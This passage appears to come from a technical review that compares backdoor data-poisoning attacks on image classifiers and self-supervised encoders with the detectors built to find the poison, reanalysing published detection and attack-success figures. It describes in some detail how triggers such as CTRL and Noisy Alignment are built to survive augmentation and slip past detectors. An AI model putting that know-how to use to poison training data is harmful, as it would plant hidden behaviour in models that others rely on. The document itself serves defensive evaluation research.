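| Activation Clustering | 32.0% | 67.1% | 100% | 2 of 7 |
| ABL | 3.2% | 59.6% | 99.3% | 2 of 7 |
| STRIP | 6.4% | 57.8% | 99.8% | 2 of 7 |
| Confusion training | 5.0% | 19.9% | 100% | 5 of 7 |
| ASSET | 1.5% | 2.7% | 9.7% | 7 of 7 |

ASSET detected more poison than confusion training overall only because of the Narcissus attack. On the other six attacks, confusion training caught 97.5% of the poison on average and ASSET caught 96.4%. ASSET had a lower false alarm rate on those six, 1.7% compared with 5.0%, and it stopped the Blended attack, which confusion training did not.

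At least one of SPECTRE's results is probably wrong. It caught 499 of the 500 Label Consistent images, yet the attack succeeded 100% of the time after retraining. Spectral Signatures missed 99 images from the same attack, but the success rate fell to 10.6%. If the one image SPECTRE missed was harmless, the average attack success rate after using SPECTRE would be about 37% instead of 50.9%.

Pan and colleagues probably also used the true amount of poison, which a real defender would not know, to set how many images Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and ABL would delete. On BadNets, Spectral Signatures caught 2,390 poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 1,360 clean ones. The total of 3,750 is one and a half times the true number of poisoned images, and the ratio is almost the same for all three detectors in nearly every test.

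### Different attacks with equal amounts of poison

The detection rates above mix the effects of the attack and the amount of poison, because the number of poisoned images ranges from 25 for Narcissus to 5,000 for WaNet. Five of the attacks can be compared at 500 poisoned images, or 9% to 10% of the target class, if we take the results for BadNets and Blended from the separate test of poison ratios.

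At this fixed amount, Activation Clustering caught 91.2% of the Label Consistent images and 90.2% of the Blended ones, but only 16.8% of the BadNets images and 11.0% of the ISSBA ones. STRIP's detection rate ranged from 10.8% on BadNets to 100% on Label Consistent. Confusion training and ASSET caught more than 95% in all five cases. Pan and colleagues argue that the earlier detectors' results vary because they rely either on a poisoned model's embeddings, which differ from trigger to trigger, or on a rule that holds for only some backdoors.

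The same comparison at 25 poisoned images helps explain the failures on Narcissus. ABL caught 18 of the 25 BadNets images but none of the Narcissus images, so the small amount of poison cannot explain its failure on Narcissus. Beatrix caught 12 BadNets images and 3 Narcissus images. Spectral Signatures caught none from either attack, which suggests that 25 images are too few for it regardless of the attack.

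### What the share of poison does to a class

The effect of the amount of poison is easiest to derive for Spectral Signatures, because its score is a squared distance from the class mean. Let e be the in-class poison ratio, and let D be the distance between the average clean embedding and the average poisoned one. If the clean average is at 0 on the line through these two averages and the poisoned average is at D, the class mean is at eD. The clean average is therefore eD from the class mean, and the poisoned average is (1 − e)D from it.

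The squared offsets are therefore e²D² for clean samples and (1 − e)²D² for poisoned ones. Weighting each by the size of its group gives the variance that the poison adds along this line:

(1 − e) × e²D² + e × (1 − e)²D² = e(1 − e)D².

If the poisoned share e is small, the poison adds little variance, and Spectral Signatures may pick a direction unrelated to the attack. Suppose the clean and poisoned examples have the same scatter, with variance s² in the direction where it is widest and t² along the line between the two groups' averages, and that these two directions are perpendicular and uncorrelated. The detector then picks the right direction only if e(1 − e)D² is larger than s² − t², where D is the distance between the averages. If s² − t² is 1, D must exceed 14.2 when e is 0.5%, 3.5 when e is 9.1%, and 2.1 when e is a third.

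If e is above one half, the variance is still large, but the class mean is closer to the poisoned samples than to the clean ones. The clean samples therefore get higher scores, and the detector deletes them first.

A poison ratio for the whole dataset has to be converted before it can be used here. If poisoned images make up a share p of the dataset and clean images of the target class make up a share q, then in a dirty-label attack

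e = p / (p + q).

In CIFAR-10, q is 10% if the attacker takes all the images from the other nine classes. The last three columns are in units of D².

| Poisoned images | Share of dataset | Share of target class (e) | Added variance | Squared offset, poisoned | Squared offset, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.990 | 0.00002 |
| 500 | 1% | 9.1% | 0.083 | 0.826 | 0.008 |
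| 2,500 | 5% | 33.3% | 0.222 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 50.0% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 66.7% | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| 25,000 | 50% | 83.3% | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.694 |

If an attacker poisons a fifth of the dataset, then two-thirds of the target class is poisoned. Other detectors should also have trouble with that much poison. Activation Clustering would delete the clean images if the defender treats the smaller cluster as suspicious, and SPECTRE's robust estimator assumes that most of the class is clean. Beatrix should be less affected, because it estimates the normal range from trusted images.

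The ISSBA results fit the derivation. Spectral Signatures found none of the 500 poisoned images, while SPECTRE found 401. SPECTRE's whitening step makes s² and t² nearly equal, so even a small added variance can stand out.

WaNet fits this explanation only partly. Its 5,000 poisoned images make up half of the target class, so poisoned and clean samples have equal offsets and the score should not separate them. Yet Spectral Signatures did far worse than chance. Of the roughly 7,500 images it flagged (15% of the dataset), only 32 were poisoned, whereas a random selection would have included about 750. Poisoned samples would score lower if they were less scattered than clean ones, but that can't fully explain the result. The target class had only 5,000 clean images, so at least about a third of the roughly 7,470 clean images flagged must have come from other classes.

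### Poison left at five ratios

Pan and colleagues counted the poisoned images that each detector missed as they increased the amount of poison.

| Attack, poisoned images | Spectral | SPECTRE | Beatrix | Activation Clustering | ABL | STRIP | Confusion training | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 25 | 25 | 23 | 13 | 22 | 7 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| BadNets, 500 | 37 | 23 | 13 | 416 | 32 | 446 | 0 | 17 |
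| BadNets, 2,500 | 109 | 109 | 155 | 238 | 365 | 1,866 | 20 | 13 |
| BadNets, 10,000 | 817 | 170 | 113 | 1,086 | 4,590 | 330 | 16 | 7 |
| BadNets, 25,000 | 7,963 | 158 | 264 | 774 | 1,944 | 1,001 | 25,000 | 4 |
| Blended, 25 | 25 | 25 | 22 | 25 | 19 | 23 | 2 | 4 |
| Blended, 500 | 86 | 44 | 53 | 49 | 41 | 413 | 16 | 2 |
| Blended, 2,500 | 6 | 5 | 803 | 866 | 1,023 | 2,068 | 33 | 0 |
| Blended, 10,000 | 226 | 27 | 31 | 306 | 4,965 | 1,669 | 3,659 | 13 |
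| Blended, 25,000 | 9,568 | 1,023 | 2,386 | 1,514 | 13,959 | 10,736 | 25,000 | 8 |

The results with little poison match the derivation's prediction. With 25 poisoned images, the three detectors that look for structure within a class (Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and Activation Clustering) missed nearly all of them. As the number rose to 500 and then 2,500, the share that Spectral Signatures missed fell from 100% to 7.4% and then 4.4% on BadNets, and from 100% to 17.2% and then 0.2% on Blended.

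This explanation fits less well when most of the target class is poisoned. With 10,000 poisoned images, Spectral Signatures should have deleted clean images first, but it missed only 8.2% of the BadNets images and 2.3% of the Blended ones. The number of images deleted may explain this. If the detector again deleted 1.5 times the number of poisoned images, it removed 15,000, which is the size of the whole target class, so the order of the scores would hardly have mattered.

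With 25,000 poisoned images, the same rule would delete 37,500 images, three-quarters of the dataset. Deleting that many at random would leave about 6,250 poisoned images. Spectral Signatures left more than that in both attacks, as one would expect if the poisoned images had lower scores than the clean ones.

The results for SPECTRE and Activation Clustering contradict the prediction more clearly. Both caught over 90% of the poison even when it made up five-sixths of the target class. The counts come without false positive rates, so it isn't clear whether the two detectors distinguished poisoned images from clean ones or deleted most of the class.

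Pan and colleagues conclude that most existing detectors work better at small poison ratios, and suggest that more poison brings the clean and poisoned features closer together. Their conclusion depends on counting the poisoned images a detector misses instead of measuring the share it misses. On BadNets, SPECTRE missed 23 poisoned images at the lowest ratio and 158 at the highest, but the share it missed fell from 92% to 0.6%.

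Other results have little to do with class means. STRIP scores each image by itself. It missed 89% of the BadNets images when there were 500 and 3% when there were 10,000, perhaps because an overlay is less likely to hide a trigger that the model has seen more often. Confusion training missed over a third of the Blended images at 20% poison and every image of both attacks at 50%, possibly because of its developers' fixed settings. The derivation also treats D as constant, but a network that has seen thousands of triggered images may place them further from clean ones than a network that has seen 25.

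ASSET left at most 17 poisoned images in any of the ten tests. One other entry is doubtful because these counts show that ABL missed 1,023 of the 2,500 Blended images, while its true positive rate in the main results implies that it missed only about 165.

### How many missed images are too many

Pan and colleagues consider a defence to have failed if it leaves more than 30 poisoned images. At a poison ratio of 0.05%, no detector can fail by this standard because there are only 25 poisoned images. Spectral Signatures passes even though it left all 25 in both attacks. At a poison ratio of 50%, a detector must catch 99.9% of the poisoned images to pass.

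The number that does harm also depends heavily on the attack. The next table combines the detection rates with the success rates after retraining.

| Attack | Detector | Poisoned images missed | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | Beatrix | 22 | 90.4% |
| Blended | Confusion training | about 48 | 31.3% |
| BadNets | Spectral Signatures | about 110 | 48.4% |
| ISSBA | SPECTRE | 99 | 14.0% |
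| Sleeper Agent | STRIP | 183 | 9.6% |
| WaNet | ASSET | 465 | 1.9% |
| WaNet | Beatrix | 890 | 2.1% |
| WaNet | ABL | about 3,600 | 90.2% |

ASSET missed 15 times as many WaNet images as the failure mark allows, and the attack still did not work. Similarly, Gao and colleagues later found that 500 WaNet images were not enough for a high success rate. By contrast, 22 Narcissus images were almost as effective as the full 25. However, the images that ASSET missed are not a random sample. As with Telltale's misses on WaNet, many may carry triggers that hardly affect the model, so they may do less harm than the same number of randomly chosen poisoned images.

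The number of poisoned images an attack needs also depends on the dataset. *RPP* tested BadNets on handwritten digits with one very large class and nine small ones. When the attacker relabelled images from the small classes as the large one, 18 poisoned images were enough for a success rate above 95%. This dataset would have passed a fixed limit of 30 poisoned images even if none of the 18 had been removed.

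An attacker who uses a weaker trigger has to poison more images for the attack to succeed reliably. In the same study, a weaker BadNets trigger succeeded only about 20% of the time at a poison ratio of 0.3%. The attacker had to poison 10% of the data to get a success rate above 90% on CIFAR-10 with a weak trigger. A weaker trigger may therefore reduce D, but the extra poisoned images raise e.

### Four attacks in one dataset

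Pan and colleagues also combined four dirty-label attacks in one copy of CIFAR-10, each aimed at a different class and using the same amount of poison as before. Together, the attacks poisoned 10,500 images (21% of the dataset), and each succeeded more than 90% of the time without a defence.

| Detector | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | ISSBA | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 88.6% | 92.6% | 0% | 98.4% | 27.2% |
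| SPECTRE | 94.6% | 98.9% | 0.2% | 84.2% | 26.5% |
| Beatrix | 92.8% | 75.9% | 50.9% | 42.6% | 2.6% |
| Activation Clustering | 58.9% | 53.3% | 79.2% | 4.6% | 42.4% |
| ABL | 89.9% | 6.7% | 0.6% | 0% | 33.7% |
| STRIP | 83.6% | 51.7% | 6.8% | 45.4% | 11.2% |
| Confusion training | 99.6% | 96.8% | 96.5% | 81.8% | 1.2% |
| ASSET | 99.7% | 100% | 86.8% | 94.2% | 0.4% |

Some detectors found an attack more easily in this mixture than by itself. Spectral Signatures' detection rate on ISSBA rose from 0% to 98.4%, probably because it could delete far more images. Its limit was 1.5 times the total amount of poison, so it flagged about 15,750 images in the mixture, compared with 750 when ISSBA was the only attack. The higher rate is therefore weak evidence that its score separates poisoned images from clean ones well.

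ABL flagged the same number of images but found almost none of the poisoned ones except those from BadNets, although it had caught most of the Blended images when Blended was the only attack. As in Alex and colleagues' test of seven attacks, one easy attack taking up the lowest losses can't fully explain the misses, because about 13,300 of the flagged images were clean.

Averaged over the four attacks, ASSET caught 95.2% of the poisoned images and confusion training 93.7%. But ASSET missed more images in total, about 700 compared with about 360, because WaNet accounts for nearly half of the poison and about 660 of ASSET's misses. Those misses may matter little, since even 890 remaining WaNet images did little harm in the single-attack tests. Confusion training missed 80 Blended images, and a smaller number had been enough to keep that attack working. ASSET's errors are therefore probably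 less dangerous, although Pan and colleagues don't report attack success rates after filtering this dataset.

All four attacks change the labels. The test does not show how the detectors would handle Narcissus mixed with other attacks, or two attacks aimed at the same class.

### Whether the ranking holds in later tests

In 2026, *RPP* tested twelve detectors, including ASSET and confusion training, on versions of CIFAR-10 with classes of unequal size. It used ten attacks, including six from the 2023 comparison, Narcissus among them, and Qi and colleagues' two adaptive attacks. All ten attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attacker relabelled images from nine small classes as the one large class.

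The paper proposes a detector, also called RPP, that adds random noise to an image three times and measures how much the model's class probabilities change. It flags images whose probabilities change unusually little compared with those of 100 trusted images. TED and IBD-PSC are detectors from 2024. The table shows averages over the ten attacks, first with the large class twice the size of each small class and then a hundred times the size.

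| Detector | TPR, 2 to 1 | FPR, 2 to 1 | TPR, 100 to 1 | FPR, 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 42.6% | 6.5% | 24.0% | 7.6% |
| Confusion training | 74.8% | 13.3% | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| ASSET | 62.2% | 26.0% | 8.0% | 6.1% |
| TED | 88.0% | 12.3% | 59.9% | 18.5% |
| IBD-PSC | 86.9% | 12.7% | 62.7% | 19.2% |
| RPP | 91.2% | 10.8% | 71.3% | 13.2% |

In the milder case, ASSET still did better on Narcissus, catching 89.0% of the poison while confusion training caught 10.6%. But it lost its overall lead, because confusion training caught more on each of the other nine attacks. On BadNets, for example, confusion training caught 75.1% and ASSET 53.3%. ASSET also wrongly flagged 31.4% of the clean images in that test, compared with 0.55% in its developers' test on balanced data.

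Class sizes may explain part of the change. When the target class makes up most of the dataset, relabelled images are a smaller share of that class. At a poison ratio of 1%, the formula above gives an in-class ratio of 9.1% in the balanced dataset, 5.2% in the milder case and 1.1% in the extreme one. The lower ratio should hurt detectors that search within a class, but it explains less about ASSET, which compares the whole dataset with its base set. *RPP* attributes the change to signals that depend on the overall distribution of the data, such as global thresholds, because the large class dominates them.

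The extreme dataset also has only about 5,450 images, and *RPP* used each detector's recommended settings without adjusting them for classes of unequal size. Other settings might have helped ASSET, but a defender can't tune a detector on poison he hasn't found yet.

All of these detectors would wrongly flag many clean images in this data. Even in the milder case, RPP wrongly flagged about one clean image in nine on average, and 24.7% of clean images in the Sleeper Agent test.

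*SCR* reports much lower false positive rates for its own detector, averaging below 2% on each of three datasets. The detector caught at least 98% of the poison in every setting. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it caught 31 percentage points more of the poison than the best older method, a variant of Beatrix. Each older method in the comparison failed on at least one attack in every dataset, much as the earlier detectors did in 2023. ASSET also looked reliable across all attacks in its own developers' tests, so SCR's results need the same kind of outside test.

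## Detecting poison in unlabelled data for self-supervised learning

The detection rates given so far come from labelled data. A backdoor forms differently without labels, and most detectors need changes before they can search for it.

### How a trigger joins a category

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give two random views of the same image similar embeddings. Saha and colleagues pasted a small coloured patch at random positions on pictures of one category, such as Rottweilers. The patch looks nearly the same in every view that contains it, whereas one view of the dog may show an ear and the other a paw. Saha and colleagues suggest that the encoder therefore learns to detect the patch very reliably. Because the patch appears only on Rottweilers, the encoder places it in the same part of the embedding space as Rottweilers. A classifier later trained on clean labelled images labels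 that part "Rottweiler", and can then give the same label to other pictures with the patch.

Another possible explanation is that the patch is sometimes visible in only one of the two views, so the encoder has to match the patch directly with a dog. Saha and colleagues tested this by adding the patch to only one view. The classifier wrongly assigned an average of 52 patched test images to the target category, compared with 461 in the ordinary attack and 23 with a clean encoder. The attack therefore seems to need the patch in both views.

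The trigger becomes linked to a region of the embedding space rather than to a class label. When Saha and colleagues poisoned the Rottweiler images in ImageNet-1k, which has many dog breeds, the five classes that gained the most triggered images were all dog breeds.

### A trigger spread over the whole image

Random cropping can cut a patch trigger out of a view. To avoid this, *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) introduces CTRL, an attack whose trigger covers the whole image. The attacker separates an image's brightness from its two colour channels, rewrites each colour channel as a sum of wave patterns, strengthens two chosen frequencies and converts the result back into an image. The pattern repeats across the image, so most crops contain some of it. It is also hard to see, because people are less sensitive to small changes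 in colour than in brightness. The attacker can use a faint version in the training images and one twice as strong at test time.

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model. Suppose the embedding of a triggered image is (1 − α)x + αr, where x is the embedding of the clean image, r is that of the trigger and α is the trigger's weight. If x⁺ and r⁺ are the corresponding embeddings in the second view, the similarity between the views is

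(1 − α)² x·x⁺ + α² r·r⁺ + α(1 − α)(x·r⁺ + r·x⁺).

The last term grows as the trigger's embedding moves towards that of the target-class image, so raising the similarity should pull the two together.

This argument is only a sketch. Contrastive methods usually scale embeddings to length 1, so two identical views have a similarity of 1 regardless of where the trigger's embedding lies. The last term matters when the views contain image and trigger in different proportions. For example, if x and r are unit vectors and α is 0.2 in one view and 0.8 in the other, the scaled similarity is 0.47 when x and r are perpendicular and 1 when they point the same way.

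With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, CTRL succeeded on 85.3% of triggered images under SimCLR, 61.9% under BYOL and 74.9% under SimSiam, which, like BYOL, only pulls views together. CTRL can also reduce accuracy on triggered images when the later task has different classes. Li and colleagues trained an encoder on poisoned CIFAR-100 images and then trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on top of it, which was 55.7% accurate on clean images and 20.5% accurate on triggered ones.

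Whether a trigger survives depends on which random changes the developer applies. Li and colleagues used crops, flips, colour changes and conversion to grey, but not blur. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) retested CTRL on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian blur and measured success rates of 11% to 22%, compared with 40% to 81% without blur.

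CTRL also undermines many detectors' assumption that the embeddings of triggered images and clean target-class images form separate clusters. In supervised training, a backdoor can work even if they do, because the model only has to give both kinds of image the same label. In contrastive learning, the attack works by bringing their embeddings together. Li and colleagues report that this makes SCAn, which looks for two groups within a class, ineffective against CTRL.

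### Noisy Alignment

An attacker who controls training can add a loss term that pulls pictures of anything at all, once they carry the trigger, towards the target class. Chen, Gui and colleagues asked why this works so much better than poisoning the data. Let u be the embedding of a target-class image, scaled to length 1, and v that of a triggered picture of something else, such as a panda. If a is the length of v along u and b is the length of the rest of v, their cosine similarity is

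a / √(a² + b²).

With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the similarity is 0.45. Doubling a or halving b raises it to 0.71. The extra loss term therefore both strengthens the link between trigger and target and suppresses the panda's own features. Earlier poisoning attacks only strengthen the link, so the encoder may still represent a triggered panda mostly as a panda.

Noisy Alignment achieves both by exploiting random cropping. The attacker builds a single image by placing a clean picture from the target class beside an unrelated picture that contains the trigger. If one random crop falls in each half, contrastive learning treats the crops as two views of the same thing and trains the encoder to give them similar representations. The unrelated picture's own features don't help with this match, so the encoder learns to ignore them when the trigger is present.

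Chen, Gui and colleagues derive the layout that makes such pairs of crops most likely. The two pictures should be the same size and touch each other, and the trigger should be in the centre of its picture. For example, if the picture is 200 pixels wide, the trigger 50 and the crop 150, every crop that fits inside the picture horizontally contains all of a centred trigger. If the trigger is at the edge, only the crop starting at that edge does. A test by Li and colleagues of the patch attack of Saha and colleagues agrees with this. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 33.2% of the time with the patch at random positions but only 10.5%, about the rate of guessing, with the patch always in one corner.

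Noisy Alignment and the one-view experiment both place the trigger in only one of the two crops. Their results differ, probably because the two crops in Noisy Alignment show different objects. In the one-view experiment, both views showed the same dog, so the encoder could match them by the dog and ignore the patch.

The table gives attack success rates on ImageNet-100, which has about 128,000 images in 100 classes. About 650 of the images were poisoned in each case.

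| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (Saha and colleagues) | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CTRL | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |

Success rates for the same attack vary widely between papers. Saha and colleagues' result for their own patch attack on MoCo v2 corresponds to about 9%, compared with the 50.9% reported by Chen, Gui and colleagues, who trained for longer and rescaled the embeddings before training the classifier. These differences may account for part of the gap.

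### Why masked autoencoders respond less

Saha and colleagues also tried their patch attack on methods that don't compare two views. Jigsaw trains a network to put shuffled pieces of an image in order, and RotNet trains it to recognise how far an image has been rotated. MSF, by contrast, extends BYOL by also pulling an image towards its nearest neighbours. The table shows how many of the 4,950 triggered test images from other categories the classifier assigned to the target category, averaged over ten targets.

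| Pretraining method | Clean encoder | Poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | 13 | 830 |
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 |
| Masked autoencoder | 13 | 82 |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 |

A masked autoencoder learns to restore hidden pixels, and its loss does not directly reward similar embeddings for different views. Saha and colleagues offer this as one possible reason for the weak effect. Another is that they fine-tuned the whole masked autoencoder on clean labelled images, which may have erased part of the backdoor. With the contrastive encoders, they trained only a linear classifier on top.

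The 2023 tests by Pan and colleagues support the first reason. In their self-supervised setting, they trained only the last layer on labelled data, yet two patch attacks on CIFAR-10 had little effect on a masked autoencoder. The classifier assigned 83 and 104 triggered images to the target class, compared with 70 without an attack. With SimCLR, the counts were 403 and 434, compared with 79 without an attack.

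Masked autoencoders are still vulnerable to some triggers. On ImageNet-100, CTRL, whose trigger covers the whole image, succeeded 30.7% of the time against the masked autoencoder, more often than against SimCLR (25.0%) or MoCo v3 (23.6%). Part of such a trigger stays visible however many pixels are hidden, so the encoder may learn to represent the trigger by restoring the rest of it.

### What the loss of labels changes

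Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and Beatrix all search one class at a time, but unlabelled data isn't divided into classes. Pan and colleagues adapted the four methods by taking embeddings from the self-supervised encoder. They state that they processed the whole dataset as a single group for Activation Clustering and Beatrix.

Without labels, the detector has to search the whole dataset instead of one class at a time, which weakens the signal. As derived above for Spectral Signatures, poison adds a variance of e(1 − e)D² to the group the detector searches, where e is the poisoned share of the group and D is the distance between the clean and poisoned averages. CTRL poisons 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, all from one class of 5,000. The poisoned share is 10% of that class but 1% of the dataset, so the added variance falls from 0.09D² with labels to 0.0099D² without them,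 a factor of about nine. If an attacker poisons half of one class in ImageNet-100, the added variance is about fifty times smaller without labels.

Variation unrelated to any attack also increases. It is large in a group that contains aeroplanes, frogs and trucks, so k-means with two clusters may separate animals from vehicles. Meanwhile, D is likely to be small, because contrastive attacks pull triggered and target-class images together.

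Pan and colleagues left out confusion training, which cannot run without labels, and STRIP, which needs class probabilities, whereas an encoder produces only embeddings.

ABL flags the images with the lowest loss early in training. Pan and colleagues replaced its classification loss with the loss of the self-supervised method. For MoCo v3 this is InfoNCE. If z is one view of an image and z⁺ is the other, the loss is

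−ln[exp(z·z⁺/τ) / Σ exp(z·zⱼ/τ)],

where the sum runs over z⁺ and views of other images in the batch, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The loss is low when the encoder can easily pick out the matching view.

A trigger can raise or lower this loss. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the batch contains two other images. A clean view with a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0 to the others has a loss of 0.29. If a trigger raises the similarity between partners to 1, the loss falls to 0.24. But if one of the other images also carries the trigger and has a similarity of 0.8 to the view, the loss rises to 0.59, because the trigger makes the two poisoned images harder to tell apart. ABL's rule that poison has the lowest loss therefore has little justification here, and the random crops also add noise to the loss.

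ASSET needs no such replacement, because its variance loss works without labels.

### The 2023 test of adapted detectors

Pan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 for 600 epochs and tested the adapted detectors on three attacks. The checkerboard and coloured-square attacks put a patch on half the images of one class, and CTRL altered 1% of the dataset. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

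| Detector | Checkerboard | Coloured square | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 0.08% / 7.89% | 0.44% / 7.87% | 1.20% / 1.50% |
| SPECTRE | 0.64% / 7.86% | 2.36% / 7.77% | 0.40% / 1.51% |
| Beatrix | 0.88% / 7.85% | 2.76% / 7.75% | 73.4% / 2.79% |
| Activation Clustering | 6.72% / 28.6% | 9.88% / 28.4% | 36.8% / 21.3% |
| ABL | 5.76% / 7.59% | 6.24% / 7.57% | 20.2% / 1.31% |
| ASSET | 91.5% / 0.67% | 96.0% / 0.25% | 97.4% / 0.69% |

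ASSET caught 95.0% of the poison on average. The best earlier detector, Beatrix, caught 25.7%, nearly all of it from CTRL.

On the two patch attacks, all five earlier detectors did worse than picking images at random, flagging a larger share of the clean images than of the poisoned ones. Spectral Signatures flagged about 3,750 images in the checkerboard test, only two of which were poisoned. A random selection of that size would have included about 188 poisoned images. The direction of greatest spread in an unsorted dataset probably separates kinds of object. If the target class lies near the middle along that direction, all the poisoned images get low scores.

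Pan and colleagues suggest that these attacks are hard to detect because they barely work. Without a defence, the classifier assigned 404 images with the checkerboard and 435 with the square to the target class, less than 10% each. A passive detector has little to find when the encoder has hardly learned the trigger. Chen, Gui and colleagues later achieved a 69.2% success rate with Saha and colleagues' patch attack on the same dataset with SimCLR, so the 2023 result doesn't show how the earlier detectors would do against a patch attack that works.

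Deleting the images ASSET flagged reduced the counts from 404 to 100 and from 435 to 87, close to the 79 of a clean encoder. For CTRL, it reduced the attack success rate to 2.47%. Removing only some of the poisoned images also helped against CTRL, unlike in many of the supervised tests. The success rate after retraining was 46.6% when ABL found 101 of the 500 poisoned images, and 16.8% when Beatrix found 367.

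The size of these improvements depends on CTRL's success rate under SimCLR without a defence, which the paper gives as 81.4% in the comparison of detectors but 61.4% in the table of ASSET's results with different encoders. The higher figure is probably right, because the text gives a rate of over 80%, and the rates after Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE, which removed almost none of the poison, are 81.3% and 81.4%.

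The paper also gives the poison ratio of the patch attacks as 0.5% in some tables and 5% in others. For CIFAR-10 it must be 5%, because half of a 5,000-image class is 2,500 images, or 5% of the dataset. A ratio of 0.5% would mean 250 poisoned images, and a true positive rate of 0.08% would then be impossible, since detecting one image would give 0.4%. For ImageNet-100 the correct figure is 0.5%, because each class makes up 1% of the dataset.

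### ASSET with other encoders

Pan and colleagues then ran ASSET with four pretraining methods on both datasets. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a small vision transformer for ImageNet-100. The table shows the share of poisoned images ASSET caught.

| Pretraining method | Dataset | Checkerboard | Coloured square | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 96.0% | 97.4% |
| MoCo v3 | CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
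| BYOL | CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| Masked autoencoder | CIFAR-10 | 97.2% | 98.2% | 97.2% |
| SimCLR | ImageNet-100 | 95.7% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MoCo v3 | ImageNet-100 | 92.5% | 90.3% | 91.4% |
| BYOL | ImageNet-100 | 90.5% | 88.6% | 97.4% |
| Masked autoencoder | ImageNet-100 | 97.8% | 94.2% | 98.8% |

ASSET's false positive rate never exceeded 0.73% on CIFAR-10 or 0.34% on ImageNet-100. In the checkerboard test with SimCLR on ImageNet-100, ASSET would have caught about 610 poisoned images and flagged about 220 clean ones. After filtering, CTRL's success rate on ImageNet-100 fell from between 23.6% and 40.9% to at most 2.12%.

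With masked autoencoders, ASSET caught 97.2% and 98.2% of the patched CIFAR-10 images, even though the patch attacks hardly affected those encoders. It seems to need only a visible difference between the suspect images and the trusted ones, not a working backdoor. That is an advantage over passive detectors, but it also suggests that ASSET might flag harmless images of a kind missing from the trusted set.

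The paper compares the methods only with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, and reports no results for the earlier detectors with these other encoders or on ImageNet-100.

ASSET's variance loss needs a fixed number of outputs, or logits. In the tests above, Pan and colleagues set this number to the number of classes in the later task. A defender may not know how many classes there will be, so Pan and colleagues repeated the CTRL test on CIFAR-10 with other values.

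| Logits | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.2% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 97.4% | 0.07% |
| 100 | 95.2% | 0.34% |
| 1,000 | 92.6% | 2.81% |

A wrong guess makes ASSET miss little additional poison, but a large overestimate produces many more false alarms. With 1,000 logits, ASSET would flag about 1,390 clean images and 463 poisoned ones, so three out of four flagged images would be clean. The exact increase is uncertain because the false positive rate in the main results is 0.69% for what appears to be the same test with ten logits, ten times the rate in this table.

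### PatchSearch against Noisy Alignment

In 2023, Tejankar and colleagues published PatchSearch, a defence specifically for self-supervised learning. It searches the unlabelled pretraining data for poisoned images and removes them. It is designed for attacks that use patches, so it does not cover CTRL, whose trigger has no patch.

Noisy Alignment is within PatchSearch's scope, since the main version of the attack uses the same coloured patches as Saha and colleagues' attack. Chen, Gui and colleagues ran PatchSearch on their poisoned ImageNet-100 data with two encoders.

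| | MoCo v2 | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed | 38,710 | 28,666 |
| Share of poison caught | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Share of removed images that were poisoned | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| ASR without a defence | 84.8% | 97.1% |
| ASR after removal | 61.0% | 77.1% |

With MoCo v2, PatchSearch deleted about 30% of the dataset and caught less than half of the poison, whereas deleting the same number of images at random would have caught about 30% of it. About 350 poisoned images remained, which is more than the attack needs. Chen, Gui and colleagues found that Noisy Alignment could succeed over half the time at a poison ratio of 0.2%, or roughly 260 images. Saha and colleagues' attack is less efficient, and had almost no effect on MoCo v2 at a ratio of 0.05%, or about 65 images.

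The limit to patches can't explain this failure, but the composition of the poisoned images may. Noisy Alignment puts the trigger on an unrelated object next to the target, whereas the older attack puts it on the target itself. However, the retest comes from Noisy Alignment's own developers, who don't report running PatchSearch on the older patch attack under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much of the failure is due to the attack and how much to their settings.

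### Detectors with more to work with

Chen, Gui and colleagues also tested detectors under easier conditions than a defender with only unlabelled data could expect. They gave SCAn 10% of the test set to learn how images normally vary within a class. On CIFAR-10, SCAn identified the target class but detected only 11.5% of the poisoned images with MoCo v2 and 28.7% with SimSiam. On ImageNet-100, it never identified the target class.

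Activation Clustering failed in a different way. If poison formed its own cluster, the target class should have had an unusually high silhouette score, but on CIFAR-10 it scored lower than the other classes. Missing labels are therefore only part of the difficulty, because the attack may leave no second cluster in the target class even when a detector can compare classes.

Beatrix and DeDe, a newer detector from 2025, did better on CIFAR-10. DeDe uses a decoder to detect triggered samples for self-supervised encoders. The next table shows the share of poisoned images each detector caught and its precision, which is the share of flagged images that were poisoned.

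| Detector and dataset | Patch (Saha and colleagues) | Noisy Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Beatrix, CIFAR-10 | 66% / 91% | 96% / 95% |
| DeDe, CIFAR-10 | 61% / 79% | 73% / 81% |
| DeDe, ImageNet-100 | 71% / 51% | 49% / 57% |

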